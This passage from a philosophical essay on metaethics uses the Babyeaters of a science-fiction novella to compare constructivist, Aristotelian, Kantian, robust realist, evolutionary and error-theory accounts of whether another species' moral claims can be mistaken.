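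So Smith can't give humans and Babyeaters separate sets of reasons and say that neither is mistaken. If ideal reasoning would lead the two species to agree, at least one is mistaken about the children now. If it wouldn't, both are mistaken in thinking that their reasons hold for everyone.

### Street's constructivism

Sharon Street, a constructivist, gives up Smith's demand for convergence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) defines constructivism as the view that if there are normative truths, they do not rest on normative facts independent of what rational agents would agree to under specified conditions. The view is appealing because such truths could still be independent of what we happen to judge now. Street's *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?* (2010) explains it through an agent's practical standpoint, the point of view of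 someone who already values things. On her account, an agent has reason to do whatever follows from that standpoint, given the non-normative facts.

This view resembles the rule that takes the standard from the agent, but its standard is what the agent's values imply, not what the agent believes they imply. An agent can therefore be deeply mistaken. Suppose a father values his children's independence above everything else he wants for them, and also thinks he has reason to arrange their careers. If the two conflict, he is wrong to think he has that reason, however sincerely he believes it. Street also thinks that valuing has a minimal structure. Someone isn't really valuing getting to the hospital if he claims to have conclusive reason to get there, knows that he must leave the house to do so, and sees no reason at all to leave.

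In *Towards a semantics for metanormative constructivism*, Schwartz and Velasco (2018) try to turn this picture into an account of the word "ought". On their account, claims about what someone ought to do are true because of agents' practical commitments. This shows how close constructivism is to an indexed predicate, though an agent's commitments may have consequences that the agent has missed.

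The table compares what happens if humans and Babyeaters still differ about the children after every correction that each philosopher allows.

| Account | What corrects the agent | Would everyone converge? | If the two species still differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis | Imagining the thing fully and asking what one would desire to desire | Not guaranteed | Each may be right about what it calls valuable |
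| Davidson | Having the non-evaluative facts straight and understanding each other | Yes, on basic values | Something must explain the failure, such as a misunderstanding |
| Smith | Having all relevant true beliefs and making one's desires coherent and unified | Yes, if there are any normative reasons | Nobody has the reasons they claim to have |
| Street | Working out what one's own values imply, given the facts | No | Each has different reasons, and neither need be mistaken |

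### The coherent Caligula

Street accepts the most uncomfortable consequence of her view. Borrowing an example from Gibbard, she considers an ideally coherent Caligula who values torturing people above everything else. He knows all the facts, including how much his victims suffer, and none of his other values conflicts with this one. In *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Street concludes that such a man would have most reason to torture people and would not be mistaken in thinking so.

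Street tries to make this easier to accept by asking what an ideally coherent Caligula would be like. The real Caligula probably wanted security and admiration, and his guards murdered him, so his cruelty may well have been a mistake by his own standard. Most cruel people also care about someone or believe something false about their victims, so a critic can appeal to that concern or correct that belief. A critic could do neither with an ideally coherent Caligula, and Street argues that we would have to imagine a creature much stranger than any human tyrant. We may feel confident that he must be making an error because we are picturing an ordinary man who would come to regret what he did.

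The reply weakens the intuition without removing it. A reader can imagine a strange creature, grant that it would never have regrets, and still think it has a reason to stop. Such a reader wants a standard that binds agents whatever they value, and Street thinks no such standard exists. Kantian constructivists agree with her that reasons come from the practical standpoint, but think every such standpoint contains a commitment to morality.

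Street's verdict concerns only Caligula's reasons and doesn't imply that he is a good man or that his victims should put up with him. Our standpoint gives us excellent reasons to lock him up, and we disagree with him in plan, since we would plan not to torture anyone even in his position. On her view, though, we can't explain our opposition by saying that he has overlooked something.

One could also ask from whose standpoint it is true that Caligula makes no mistake. Street maintains that constructivism holds from every possible standpoint. *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality* argues that this claim is inconsistent with her constructivism about reasons for belief. If so, she has to give up one of them. She could keep the verdict on Caligula by holding that reasons for belief, unlike reasons for action, don't depend on a standpoint.

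### Are the Babyeaters coherent Caligulas?

Like Caligula, the Babyeaters know how much their victims suffer and continue anyway. They chose not to prevent the extra births when technology allowed it, which suggests that they value the eating for itself and not just as a way to feed the tribe. Lewis's test seems to support them too. A Babyeater parent may not want to eat its child, but it honours parents who overcome that reluctance, so it presumably wants to want to eat its child. It also has some acquaintance with the children's side, because every adult once lived in the pen.

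People often value overcoming a feeling that they also value having. Someone who admires courage, for example, need not want to be fearless, because courage requires fear. Similarly, the Babyeaters think eating a child is noble because the parent loves it. A critic might say that loving a child and eating it is incoherent, but the Babyeaters would lose what they admire if they stopped loving their children to become more coherent.

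The pressure towards coherence could still help the critic. The Babyeaters admire sacrifice, but when a parent gives up a child, it is the child who dies, without having agreed to it. If they admire giving up something of one's own, their practice fits that ideal badly. They might reply that a child belongs to its tribe. A human could then ask why they honour the parent and not the tribe. Nobody can say in advance how a Babyeater would answer such questions, but there are no similar questions to ask a Caligula who simply enjoys torture.

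The novella doesn't describe the Babyeaters' values well enough to show whether those values would survive this kind of questioning. The specialist predicts that the Babyeaters would exterminate themselves if humans convinced them of their guilt, which suggests that they can at least conceive of having been wrong all along. That distinguishes them from the paperclip maximiser, which is defined as having the same values before and after reflection.

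Street's theory also makes it harder to speak of one standard for the whole species. A Babyeater child that runs from the pen has its own standpoint and values staying alive. It is mistaken about its reasons only if its other values imply that it should submit. So even if the parents make no mistake by their own standard, the theory doesn't imply that the child makes one by running.

### Good of its kind

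A different approach bases the standard on the kind of living thing the agent is, rather than on what the agent wants. Caligula could then be at fault however coherent he was, because he may be a bad human being.

This view relies on a distinction between two kinds of adjective that Peter Geach drew in *Good and Evil* (1956) and Freiman explains in *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* (2014). A gold coin is gold and is a coin, and gold things of every kind have something in common. A big ant, however, is big only for an ant. Geach called adjectives like "gold" predicative and adjectives like "big" attributive, and he thought "good" was attributive, so we can't tell what makes something good until we know what kind of thing it is.

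This suggests a reply to Moore's open question argument. Freiman compares goodness to being genuine. It seems an open question whether being genuine is the same as having been painted by Vermeer. But a genuine Vermeer and a genuine gold coin meet different tests, which depend on what each is presented as, so we shouldn't conclude that genuineness is a mysterious extra property. If "good" works the same way, there is no single property that all good things share.

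The kind we judge a thing by doesn't have to be the one that suits our purposes. The philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse imagines Hare choosing a cactus because it is diseased and dying. She says he could call it a good present for a mother-in-law he detested, but not a good cactus. A cactus is a living thing, so the standard for a good one depends on how cacti live.

Michael Thompson examined sentences that describe how a species lives, which he called natural-historical judgements. "The domestic cat has four legs" is true even though some cats have three. Such sentences don't mean that most members of the species fit the description. Mayflies breed shortly before they die, yet most die long before they can breed. Together, these judgements describe a life-form and let us identify defects. If the cat has four legs and this cat has three, it lacks something a cat should have.

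In *Natural Goodness* (2001), Foot added an account of which of these facts matter. A blue tit has a blue patch on its head, but if the patch plays no part in the bird's life, a blue tit without one isn't defective. Hunting in packs does play a part in a wolf's life, because that is how wolves get their food. So a free-riding wolf, which eats what the pack kills but doesn't join the hunt, is defective as a wolf, even if it is healthy and eats better than the others.

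Foot judged human beings in the same way. People need to be able to rely on one another's promises, so someone who breaks promises whenever it pays has a defect comparable to the wolf's. Her earlier work had restricted what moral words can be about, and she now explained why human good and harm matter to them. By this standard the coherent Caligula has a defective will. Wanting to be as he is doesn't remove the defect, just as liking to free-ride wouldn't remove the wolf's.

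### What the twins and we can disagree about

Freiman uses this view to answer Moral Twin Earth. He grants that "good" means the same thing on both planets and picks out members of a kind that function well. The twins say that a good human being maximises happiness, while people on Earth say that one has the virtues Aristotelians describe. (Horgan and Timmons gave the planets the opposite roles, but this doesn't affect the argument.) If humans and twins have the same characteristic way of living, "good human being" refers to the same people in both languages. The two sides therefore contradict each other, and at least one is mistaken.

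He compares this to a dispute about lions. Suppose lions live in exactly the same way on both planets, but the twins' zoologists say that good lions have weak jaws and dull claws. Those zoologists have made a mistake about lions, and more observation could correct it. Nobody would conclude that "good" means something different on the twins' planet.

The answer works only if the theory also settles which people count as good. Foot thought the theory rules out utilitarianism from the start, because utilitarians call whole outcomes good, and "outcome" doesn't name a kind of thing with a characteristic way of functioning. But we understand someone who says it was a good thing that the children survived, and the speaker doesn't seem to be comparing their survival with other outcomes the way we compare cacti. Freiman doesn't claim to have ruled out every rival theory. He also leaves it to other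 Aristotelians to say what characteristic human functioning is, and they disagree.

Horgan and Timmons say that the twins feel more guilt and less sympathy than we do. Freiman thinks a moderate difference wouldn't matter, since humans already vary in these respects. He then considers drastically different twins who resemble worker ants with the power of reason. They are impartial towards their own relatives, indifferent to their own lives and pleasures, and wholly devoted to the group. He accepts that a good twin would then differ from a good human, but finds this no more troubling than a good lion differing from a good elephant. Naturalists claim only that moral facts can't differ where the natural facts are the same, and here the natural facts differ.

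That defends naturalism, but it doesn't account for the disagreement the original story was meant to bring out. Suppose an ant-like twin condemns a human mother for saving her own child instead of two strangers. The mother could agree that no good twin would do what she did and still reject the criticism. If the twin then accepts that she is a good human being, it may have nothing left to say about good and bad specimens. Yet the two may still have different plans for what to do in her position, so talk of good and bad specimens doesn't express their whole disagreement.

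### A species that eats its young

The Babyeaters are a harder test than the ant-like twins because eating their young, which is what we object to, seems to be part of their way of living. Some fish that guard their eggs also eat part of the clutch, and nobody thinks this makes them defective. The Babyeaters' ancestors needed to cull their young because a tribe that didn't would starve. A parent who hid a child benefited from the tribe without doing its part, as the free-riding wolf does. On Foot's account, the parent who spared its child was apparently the defective one.

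We describe the life of the mayfly by what the survivors do, even though most mayflies never grow up. So pointing out that most of the children never grow up doesn't help either.

A better reply for a defender of Foot is that the Babyeaters' circumstances have changed. They can now prevent births, so the culling may no longer do for them what hunting does for wolves. It might have no more function than a blue tit's patch, though it still kills children. If Babyeaters need the things they praise, such as friendship and loyalty, a Babyeater that spared its children would lack nothing it needed to live well.

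But the reply depends on which facts belong to their form of life. Their honour, stories and bonds with one another all developed around the practice, so giving it up might damage much else that they live by. Describing a creature with a culture partly means describing what it has come to value, and the more of those values we include, the less the standard differs from what the agent happens to want. If we leave culture out, we may be describing an ancestor that no longer exists.

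If the practice does belong to the Babyeaters' form of life, the Aristotelian has to accept two compatible truths: a good Babyeater eats its children, and a good human tries to save them. The second gives the crew no reason to stay away, and even implies that something would be wrong with a human who watched the children die and felt nothing. But the crew could not truthfully tell the parents that they were bad parents of their kind.

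### When the wolf can ask why

John McDowell raised a different difficulty in *Two Sorts of Naturalism* (1995). He imagined a wolf that acquires reason. It knows that wolves need to cooperate in the hunt, but it can now consider alternatives, such as lying around and still taking a share of the kill. If we tell it that wolves hunt in packs, it can accept this and still ask why it should join in.

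A wolf without reason simply acts on its nature. Once the wolf can reason, it can step back and ask what to do, and a fact about its species becomes one more consideration for it to weigh. The same is true of Caligula, who could agree that he is a terrible specimen of humanity and still ask why he should want to be a good one. A defect alone doesn't show that an agent has reasoned badly, since a wolf with a lame leg is defective but hasn't made a mistake.

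Foot tried to close this gap by denying that practical rationality has a standard separate from goodness. On her account, a human who sees that he has promised and gives this no weight is reasoning badly, because giving weight to promises is part of reasoning well for humans. She also held that he can't use a narrower idea of rationality to ask whether he should be good.

If reasoning well depends on an agent's form of life, Caligula is mistaken as well as defective, because his deliberation leaves out considerations that a human being should respond to. But this view has a problem when we apply it to other species. A Babyeater may reason well when it gives great weight to the honour of eating its child, and a reasoning wolf may have to judge its question about the hunt by the standards of wolves.

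McDowell's own solution appeals to upbringing rather than biological need. He thinks a good upbringing gives people a second nature, which lets them see certain facts as reasons, and that they can question any one of these reasons only by relying on other reasons. That describes human moral thinking well, and it explains why the bare facts about wolves can't settle the wolf's question. But the Babyeaters bring up their surviving children carefully too. A Babyeater who asked why it should eat its own child would have to start from what its upbringing had taught it to see as a reason.

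## Claims mistaken by a standard that binds every agent

Suppose the Babyeaters' values survive every question a critic can ask, and eating children really is part of how their kind lives. Then they make no mistake by their own standard. Anyone who still thinks they are mistaken needs a standard that binds the Babyeaters whether or not they accept it, and has to explain where that standard comes from and how a human could know what it requires.

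### Darwin's bees

One hope is that intelligent creatures of every kind would arrive at the same morality. Darwin argued in *Descent of Man* (1871) that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect was about as developed as ours, though not necessarily the same morality. On his account, an impulse such as hunger fades once satisfied, while sympathy for companions is always present. An animal that remembers satisfying its hunger against its sympathy will be dissatisfied with itself for letting a passing instinct override a lasting one. Language then lets the community express how each member ought to act, and habit strengthens obedience.

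But Darwin thought consciences could differ in content. If humans were raised in exactly the same conditions as hive bees, he wrote, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", as worker bees kill the drones, and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. The Babyeaters are similar, because their sacred duty also began as something the group needed to survive.

The philosopher Frances Power Cobbe defends a moral law common to all free agents in the universe in her review "Darwinism in Morals" (1871), reprinted in Stone's *Frances Power Cobbe*. She allowed that duties vary with circumstances. We know from geometry that a triangle has half the area of a rectangle with the same base and height, but we have to measure a field to learn whether it is such a triangle. Similarly, we know by intuition that we should love our neighbour, and we learn from experience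 what our neighbour needs. In a world where nobody needed food, there would be no duty to feed the hungry. But Cobbe rejected with horror the idea of a conscience with its principles reversed. She thought that Darwin had left conscience like a compass needle with no pole to point to, and that no principle of benevolence could stretch far enough to cover worker bees' killing of drones.

Cobbe warned that general acceptance of this theory would sound "the knell of the virtue of mankind". Darwin replied in his second edition that he hoped few people had so weak a hold on their belief in virtue. In *Agnostic morality* (1883), Cobbe wrote that ten years' observation had only made her surer of her warning. Darwin has the stronger position, because a theory's bad effects on those who believe it don't make it false.

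Two of her other arguments bear more directly on the Babyeaters. She claimed that peoples who killed their old or newborn members did so because they found it useful, and that nobody had reported their taking pride in it as a duty. Her evidence was Victorian hearsay about foreign peoples, and even good evidence about humans wouldn't show what another species could come to feel. She also argued that Darwin had explained regret but not remorse. You feel regret if you accidentally cause a friend's death while trying to save him from drowning, but if you let him drown out of jealousy, you feel remorse for the rest of your life, even if nobody could ever find out. The Babyeaters seem capable of remorse, since the ship's specialist expects that they would exterminate themselves if they became convinced of their guilt. So we can at least imagine a creature that has as deep a conscience as Cobbe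 wanted and still feels morally bound to eat its children.

The philosopher Henry Sidgwick reviewed Cobbe's essays in 1872 and thought she had misread Darwin. As Stone explains, Sidgwick took Darwin to be making the harmless point that different acts promote the general happiness in different circumstances. He added that a superior bee would aspire to a milder solution to the hive's population problem. Darwin doubted this, because he believed that many human societies had solved the same problem by killing infant girls.

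The Babyeaters are superior bees in Sidgwick's sense, but they have turned down the milder solution of preventing births. Sidgwick could still call them mistaken, because he held in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that reason itself shows that one individual's good matters no more than another's from the point of view of the universe. His case against the Babyeaters would then rest on this principle, and a prediction about what superior bees would do adds nothing to it.

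More recent writers have disagreed about the same prediction. Michael Ruse, a philosopher of biology, asked in the title of a 1985 essay, "Is Rape Wrong on Andromeda?" He and the biologist E. O. Wilson reject the idea that such questions have answers independent of a species' history. In *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science* (1986), they complain that philosophers treat ethical premises like mathematical truths that owe nothing to human evolution. In *Evolutionary Theory and Christian Ethics*, Ruse finds in Darwinism "an essential relativism about morality". If he is right, what is wrong on Andromeda depends on how the Andromedans evolved. In *The Fermi Paradox in Evolutionary Ethics*, Richards (2019) agrees that human morality comes from an evolved capacity, but argues that an alien race with a radically different moral system is impossible.

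In Richards's favour, any species that lives in groups needs members who help one another and punish cheats, and the Babyeaters do both. But a tribe could meet these needs and still eat its young. Even if every species converged on the same moral beliefs, we would learn only what evolved creatures come to believe. If every species in the galaxy favoured its own kin over strangers, it wouldn't follow that a lone species of impartial creatures was mistaken. Agreement is evidence of truth only if the truth helps explain it, as it would if many species independently discovered the same prime numbers.

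### Kant, Korsgaard and the shmagent

While Darwin was preparing his book, Cobbe pressed him to read a translation of Kant's moral philosophy, and he returned it within days after what she believed was a cursory look. Kant held that the moral law comes from reason, so it binds all rational beings, however they evolved. One formulation of the law requires us to act only on principles that we could will as universal laws. The Babyeaters might pass this test, because they want every parent of every species to eat its children, and each adult knows that it could have been eaten. Another formulation forbids treating rational beings merely as means. The Babyeaters do worse on this one, since their children talk and reason, and the parents override their protests for the sake of honour and the tribe.

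But why should a Babyeater care about Kant's law? The philosopher Christine Korsgaard, in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), tries to show that it is already committed to it. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. A creature that can reflect on its impulses can't act on one without treating it as a reason.
2. What it treats as a reason depends on some identity that it values, such as being a parent or a member of a tribe.
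3. It could question any such identity. What it can't give up is the need for some identity or other, which it has because it is a reflective creature.
4. So in valuing anything, it implicitly values its own nature as a reflective creature, which Korsgaard calls its humanity.
5. Reasons aren't private, so it must also value this nature in others.

To support the last step, she imagines that you are tormenting a stranger, who asks how you would like it if someone did that to you. She thinks you would resent it as well as dislike it, because you would think that your objection gave the other person a reason to stop. You then have to admit that the stranger's objection gives you a reason too. If this argument succeeds, a Babyeater that ignores a child's screams contradicts something it can't help valuing.

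In the same volume, the philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that an idealised Mafioso could reflect on his life and still endorse a code of strength and honour. Korsgaard replied that the Mafioso has stopped reflecting too soon. Reflection has its own rule, to continue until no further question arises, and she thinks following it would have led him to morality.

A Babyeater might follow Korsgaard's rule and reach a different conclusion. If asked how it would like to be eaten, it could answer that the adults nearly did eat it, and that it would have been wrong to resent this. It agrees that reasons are public but thinks they favour honour. Korsgaard needs the further claim that the Babyeater's reflective nature outranks its honour whenever the two conflict, and it isn't obvious that a creature must accept this in order to act.

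The philosopher David Enoch raised a different difficulty in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006). Korsgaard treats moral requirements as constitutive of action, meaning that nothing counts as acting unless it is subject to them, just as nothing counts as playing chess unless it follows certain rules. Enoch imagines someone who grants this but asks why he should be an agent. This person is content to be a "shmagent", who does things very similar to actions but lacks the aim that agency requires. The rules of agency, like those of chess, seem to give you reasons only if you have a reason to take part.

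Luca Ferrero and others reply that we can't opt out of agency. Someone who asks for a reason to be an agent is already weighing reasons, which is what agents do, so the shmagent can't state his challenge without giving up his position. Enoch answers that being unable to avoid something doesn't give it authority. If you couldn't stop playing chess, you could still ask whether there was any reason to win.

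The reply to Enoch is most convincing when the standard requires very little. Plausibly, nobody can act without taking some means to some end, and there would be little point in arguing with an agent that never did. But the Babyeaters and the paperclip maximiser already meet that standard. A standard that rules out eating children has to require much more, and the more it requires, the easier it is to imagine a creature that chooses, plans and argues without meeting it. The maximiser never questions its goal, so it may even be a shmagent by Korsgaard's definition, in which case her argument doesn't apply to it.

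### Reasons that hold whatever anyone values

Enoch rejects Korsgaard's argument because he thinks morality needs no such support. In *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011), he defends robust realism, the view that some truths about reasons don't depend on what anyone wants, accepts or is committed to, and can't be restated in non-normative terms. Derek Parfit defends a similar view in *On What Matters* (2011). He holds that our reasons come from facts about the things we might want or do, not from our desires. On this view, a Babyeater parent has a reason to spare its child because of what being eaten is like for the child. Even a parent whose desires are perfectly coherent can fail to respond to that reason.

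Parfit's best-known case for this view comes from *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagines a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays. Offered a choice between agony next Tuesday and a slight pain on Wednesday, he chooses the agony. He has no strange theory about Tuesdays. He knows that the pain will be just as bad and that he will feel it, and when Tuesday comes he minds it as much as anyone would. Parfit thinks this attitude is plainly irrational, because the day of the week is no reason to prefer agony to a slight pain. If he is right, an agent can know all the facts, have consistent values and still want what it has most reason not to want.

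Street replies to this case in the 2009 article where she also defends the coherent Caligula. She accepts that if the man's indifference followed from everything he valued, he would have no reason to avoid the agony. She argues that we find this absurd partly because we haven't imagined him properly. As Parfit describes him, he will spend Tuesday regretting what he chose on Monday. That looks like a conflict within his own values, so we may be calling him irrational for a reason that Street can accept too. We could remove the conflict by making him indifferent to the pain even while he has it, but he would then be so unlike us that it is no longer clear he is in agony.

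I think the reply weakens Parfit's example without defeating it. Even a reader who sets aside the man's later regret can find it strange to treat "it will be a Tuesday" as settling anything. Street has to say that this strangeness reflects only how different the man's values are from ours.

The example also doesn't cover the Babyeaters, because the man harms only himself. To extend it to them, Parfit needs to add that someone else's agony gives me a reason too. The Babyeaters don't deny that, since they count the suffering as bad. By Parfit's standard, their mistake must be in how they weigh the suffering against other considerations. That kind of mistake is harder to see than the mistake of thinking it matters whether a day is a Tuesday.

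Enoch argues from conflicts between people that moral claims are about something other than our responses. Suppose two friends want to spend the afternoon together, but one prefers tennis and the other a film. Neither should insist on getting her way, since her preference counts for no more than her friend's, and tossing a coin would be fair. If moral conflicts also came down to preferences, he says, a similar compromise would be appropriate. But it would be grotesque for the human crew to propose that the Babyeaters eat their children only in alternate years, and to regard this as fair to both sides.

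Expressivists can accept the verdict but reject the conclusion. The crew's attitude to the children, unlike a preference for one kind of afternoon, includes a refusal to trade the children's lives for fairness between adults. The human standard alone is therefore enough reason for the crew to treat the two conflicts differently. But the Babyeaters presumably shouldn't compromise by their own standard either, so the argument doesn't show which side is entitled to stand firm.

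Robust realists must also assume that the Babyeaters' word for "reason" means the same as ours. They might argue that both words refer to the same property because that property is privileged. Otherwise they face Eklund's question for ardent realists of why anyone should follow reasons rather than some counterpart.

### How could evolved creatures know?

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), Street asks how we could have found out about such reasons. Natural selection has strongly influenced what we value. If we had evolved more like lions, she suggests, males might often feel required to kill another male's young, and the mothers might not hold it against them. Realists have to say whether the pressures that shaped our values were related to the independent truth about reasons.

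If the origin of our values had no connection to whether they are correct, they would be correct only by remarkable luck. Street compares this to setting off for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the boat's course. Careful reflection wouldn't help much, because we test each value against others that have the same origin.

If there was a connection, realists need to explain it. They might claim that detecting true reasons helped our ancestors survive, just as detecting predators did. But a simpler explanation is that ancestors who felt they had reason to look after their children did so, and therefore left more descendants. This explanation works equally well whether or not the feeling was true.

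The conclusion can be that we lack grounds for our values, even if they are true. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad 2024) illustrates this with a case inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to produce that belief. Baobabs might still be native to Australia, but you have lost your grounds for thinking so, because the pill would have given you the belief whether or not it was true.

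Human readers of the novella can easily apply this to the aliens. The specialist explains the Babyeaters' sacred duty by their need to cull the pen, and his explanation doesn't require the duty to be real. But a Babyeater biologist could explain human tenderness towards children just as well, by pointing out that humans have few offspring and that each one takes years of care. Her explanation doesn't require our duty to be real either, so if the specialist has exposed a mistake, we may be making the same one.

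Some philosophers hope to break this symmetry by debunking only certain values. Dale and Saad cite an argument by Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer that evolution undermines egoistic values but not impartial concern for everyone. Natural selection would hardly favour caring about strangers as much as about oneself, so perhaps we came to approve of such concern by reasoning. This would help the crew, since impartial concern includes concern for the aliens' children. Street can reply that someone who reasons from concern for her family to concern for everyone must start from the thought that suffering is bad, and that evolution strongly influenced that thought.

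Enoch accepts that realists owe an explanation and offers one that doesn't require anybody to detect reasons. He assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection favoured creatures whose values promoted survival, so it pushed them towards valuing something that really is good, and reflection could then improve on that starting point. This would explain the match between our values and the truth without relying on luck. But the explanation uses a value judgment to defend our value judgments, and a Babyeater could do the same by assuming that culling the young is somewhat good and concluding that selection had pushed its species towards the truth.

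Enoch can fairly answer that no belief-forming method can be defended without relying on some belief. For example, we rely on our eyes when we explain how eyes came to be reliable. This answer may be enough for a human who is worried about luck, but it gives her no independent way to show that the Babyeater's assumption, rather than her own, is false.

If robust realism is correct, the Babyeaters and we can't both be right about the children, whatever either species can prove. The dilemma threatens our confidence about which of us is wrong, but it doesn't make the Babyeaters' claim any truer. Street uses it to recommend her constructivism, which avoids the problem by making reasons depend on what agents value. Dale and Saad draw a comparison with etiquette. Nobody worries that evolution might have kept us from knowing the true rules of etiquette, because our attitudes determine what the rules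 are.

### Mackie's error theory

The philosopher J. L. Mackie agreed with the realists about what moral claims mean and with Street that the world contains no values independent of us. In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), he argued that someone who calls an act wrong normally claims that there is an objective requirement not to do it, whatever the agent wants. He thought there were no such requirements and concluded that these claims are false. This view is called the error theory.

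One of Mackie's arguments is based on the variety of moral codes. People seem to approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, rather than the other way around. Different ways of life therefore explain why codes differ better than differences in how clearly people perceive one set of values. The Babyeaters fit this pattern well. Mackie knew that people also disagree about history and biology, though nobody doubts that there are truths in those subjects. But he thought scientific disagreements usually come from thin evidence or bad guesses, while moral disagreements usually don't.

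His other argument is that objective values would be very strange, unlike anything else we know of. A fact would have to contain a demand that someone act, and we would need a special faculty to perceive it. At one point Mackie describes such a value as something that anyone acquainted with it would pursue. Parfit and Enoch can reject that description, since they hold that an agent may remain unmoved by a reason, even one it recognises. The paperclip maximiser is therefore not a problem for their view. But part of the strangeness remains, because they still believe in requirements that apply to the maximiser and that nothing in its psychology or physical surroundings explains.

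This means that every party to the dispute about the children is mistaken. "It is our duty to eat them" is false because no objective requirement to eat children exists, and "It is wrong to eat them" is false because no objective requirement forbids it. The parties do contradict each other in the sense that matters to realists, since the two claims can't both be true, but both can be false.

If the Babyeater says only "It is not wrong", the sentence seems to deny a false claim and so should be true. The error theory would then imply that the Babyeaters are right, which is an awkward result. Error theorists answer that the sentence has two uses. It may mean only that no requirement forbids the act. It is then true, but this doesn't make the act permissible, because if permission has to come from an objective standard, "It is not permissible" is also true. Or it may mean that an objective standard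 permits the act, and then it is false.

One way to resist Mackie is to deny that ordinary moral claims assume a standard that binds every agent. The experiments on Pentars and stabbings support this only in part. Many participants wouldn't say that the alien must be mistaken, but large majorities called killing a healthy child wrong whatever the cultural norms. People may not have a settled view about whether their moral claims assume such a standard. If so, Mackie has found an error in what some speakers mean on some occasions, not in moral language as a whole.

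Terence Cuneo also objected in *The Normative Web* (2007) that if requirements that hold regardless of what we want are too strange to exist, then there are no such requirements on belief either, so the evidence doesn't require anyone to accept the error theory. Error theorists can consistently accept this and say they are only claiming that the theory is true, but then they can't make the usual complaint against people who hear a good argument and ignore it.

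Mackie thought people should keep morality, which he treated as something for humans to make because they need it to live together. He spent most of his book on what its content should be. His theory therefore allows the crew to oppose the Babyeaters, but not to claim that the universe requires them to.

The table gives the Babyeater's claim as "It is our duty to eat our children", on the assumption that the moral words in it mean what ours do.

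| View | Is the claim false? | Why? | Does the same verdict threaten human claims? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin, as Ruse develops him | Not by any standard beyond the species | Each social species acquires a conscience suited to its way of life | Yes, human claims have no wider authority either |
| Cobbe | Yes | It reverses a law that binds every free agent | Only where our own conscience departs from that law |
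| Sidgwick | Yes, now that they can prevent births | The practice causes suffering that nobody needs to suffer | Only those that conflict with the general happiness |
| Korsgaard | Yes, if acting commits an agent to valuing others' humanity | The parents deny in their children what they must value in themselves | Not if her argument works; if it fails, human claims lose this support as well |
| Parfit and Enoch | Yes, if the child's suffering outweighs the parents' honour | Reasons don't depend on what anyone values | It doesn't make them false, but the Darwinian dilemma threatens our grounds for them |
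| Mackie | Yes | No objective requirement exists | Yes, "Eating the children is wrong" is false for the same reason |
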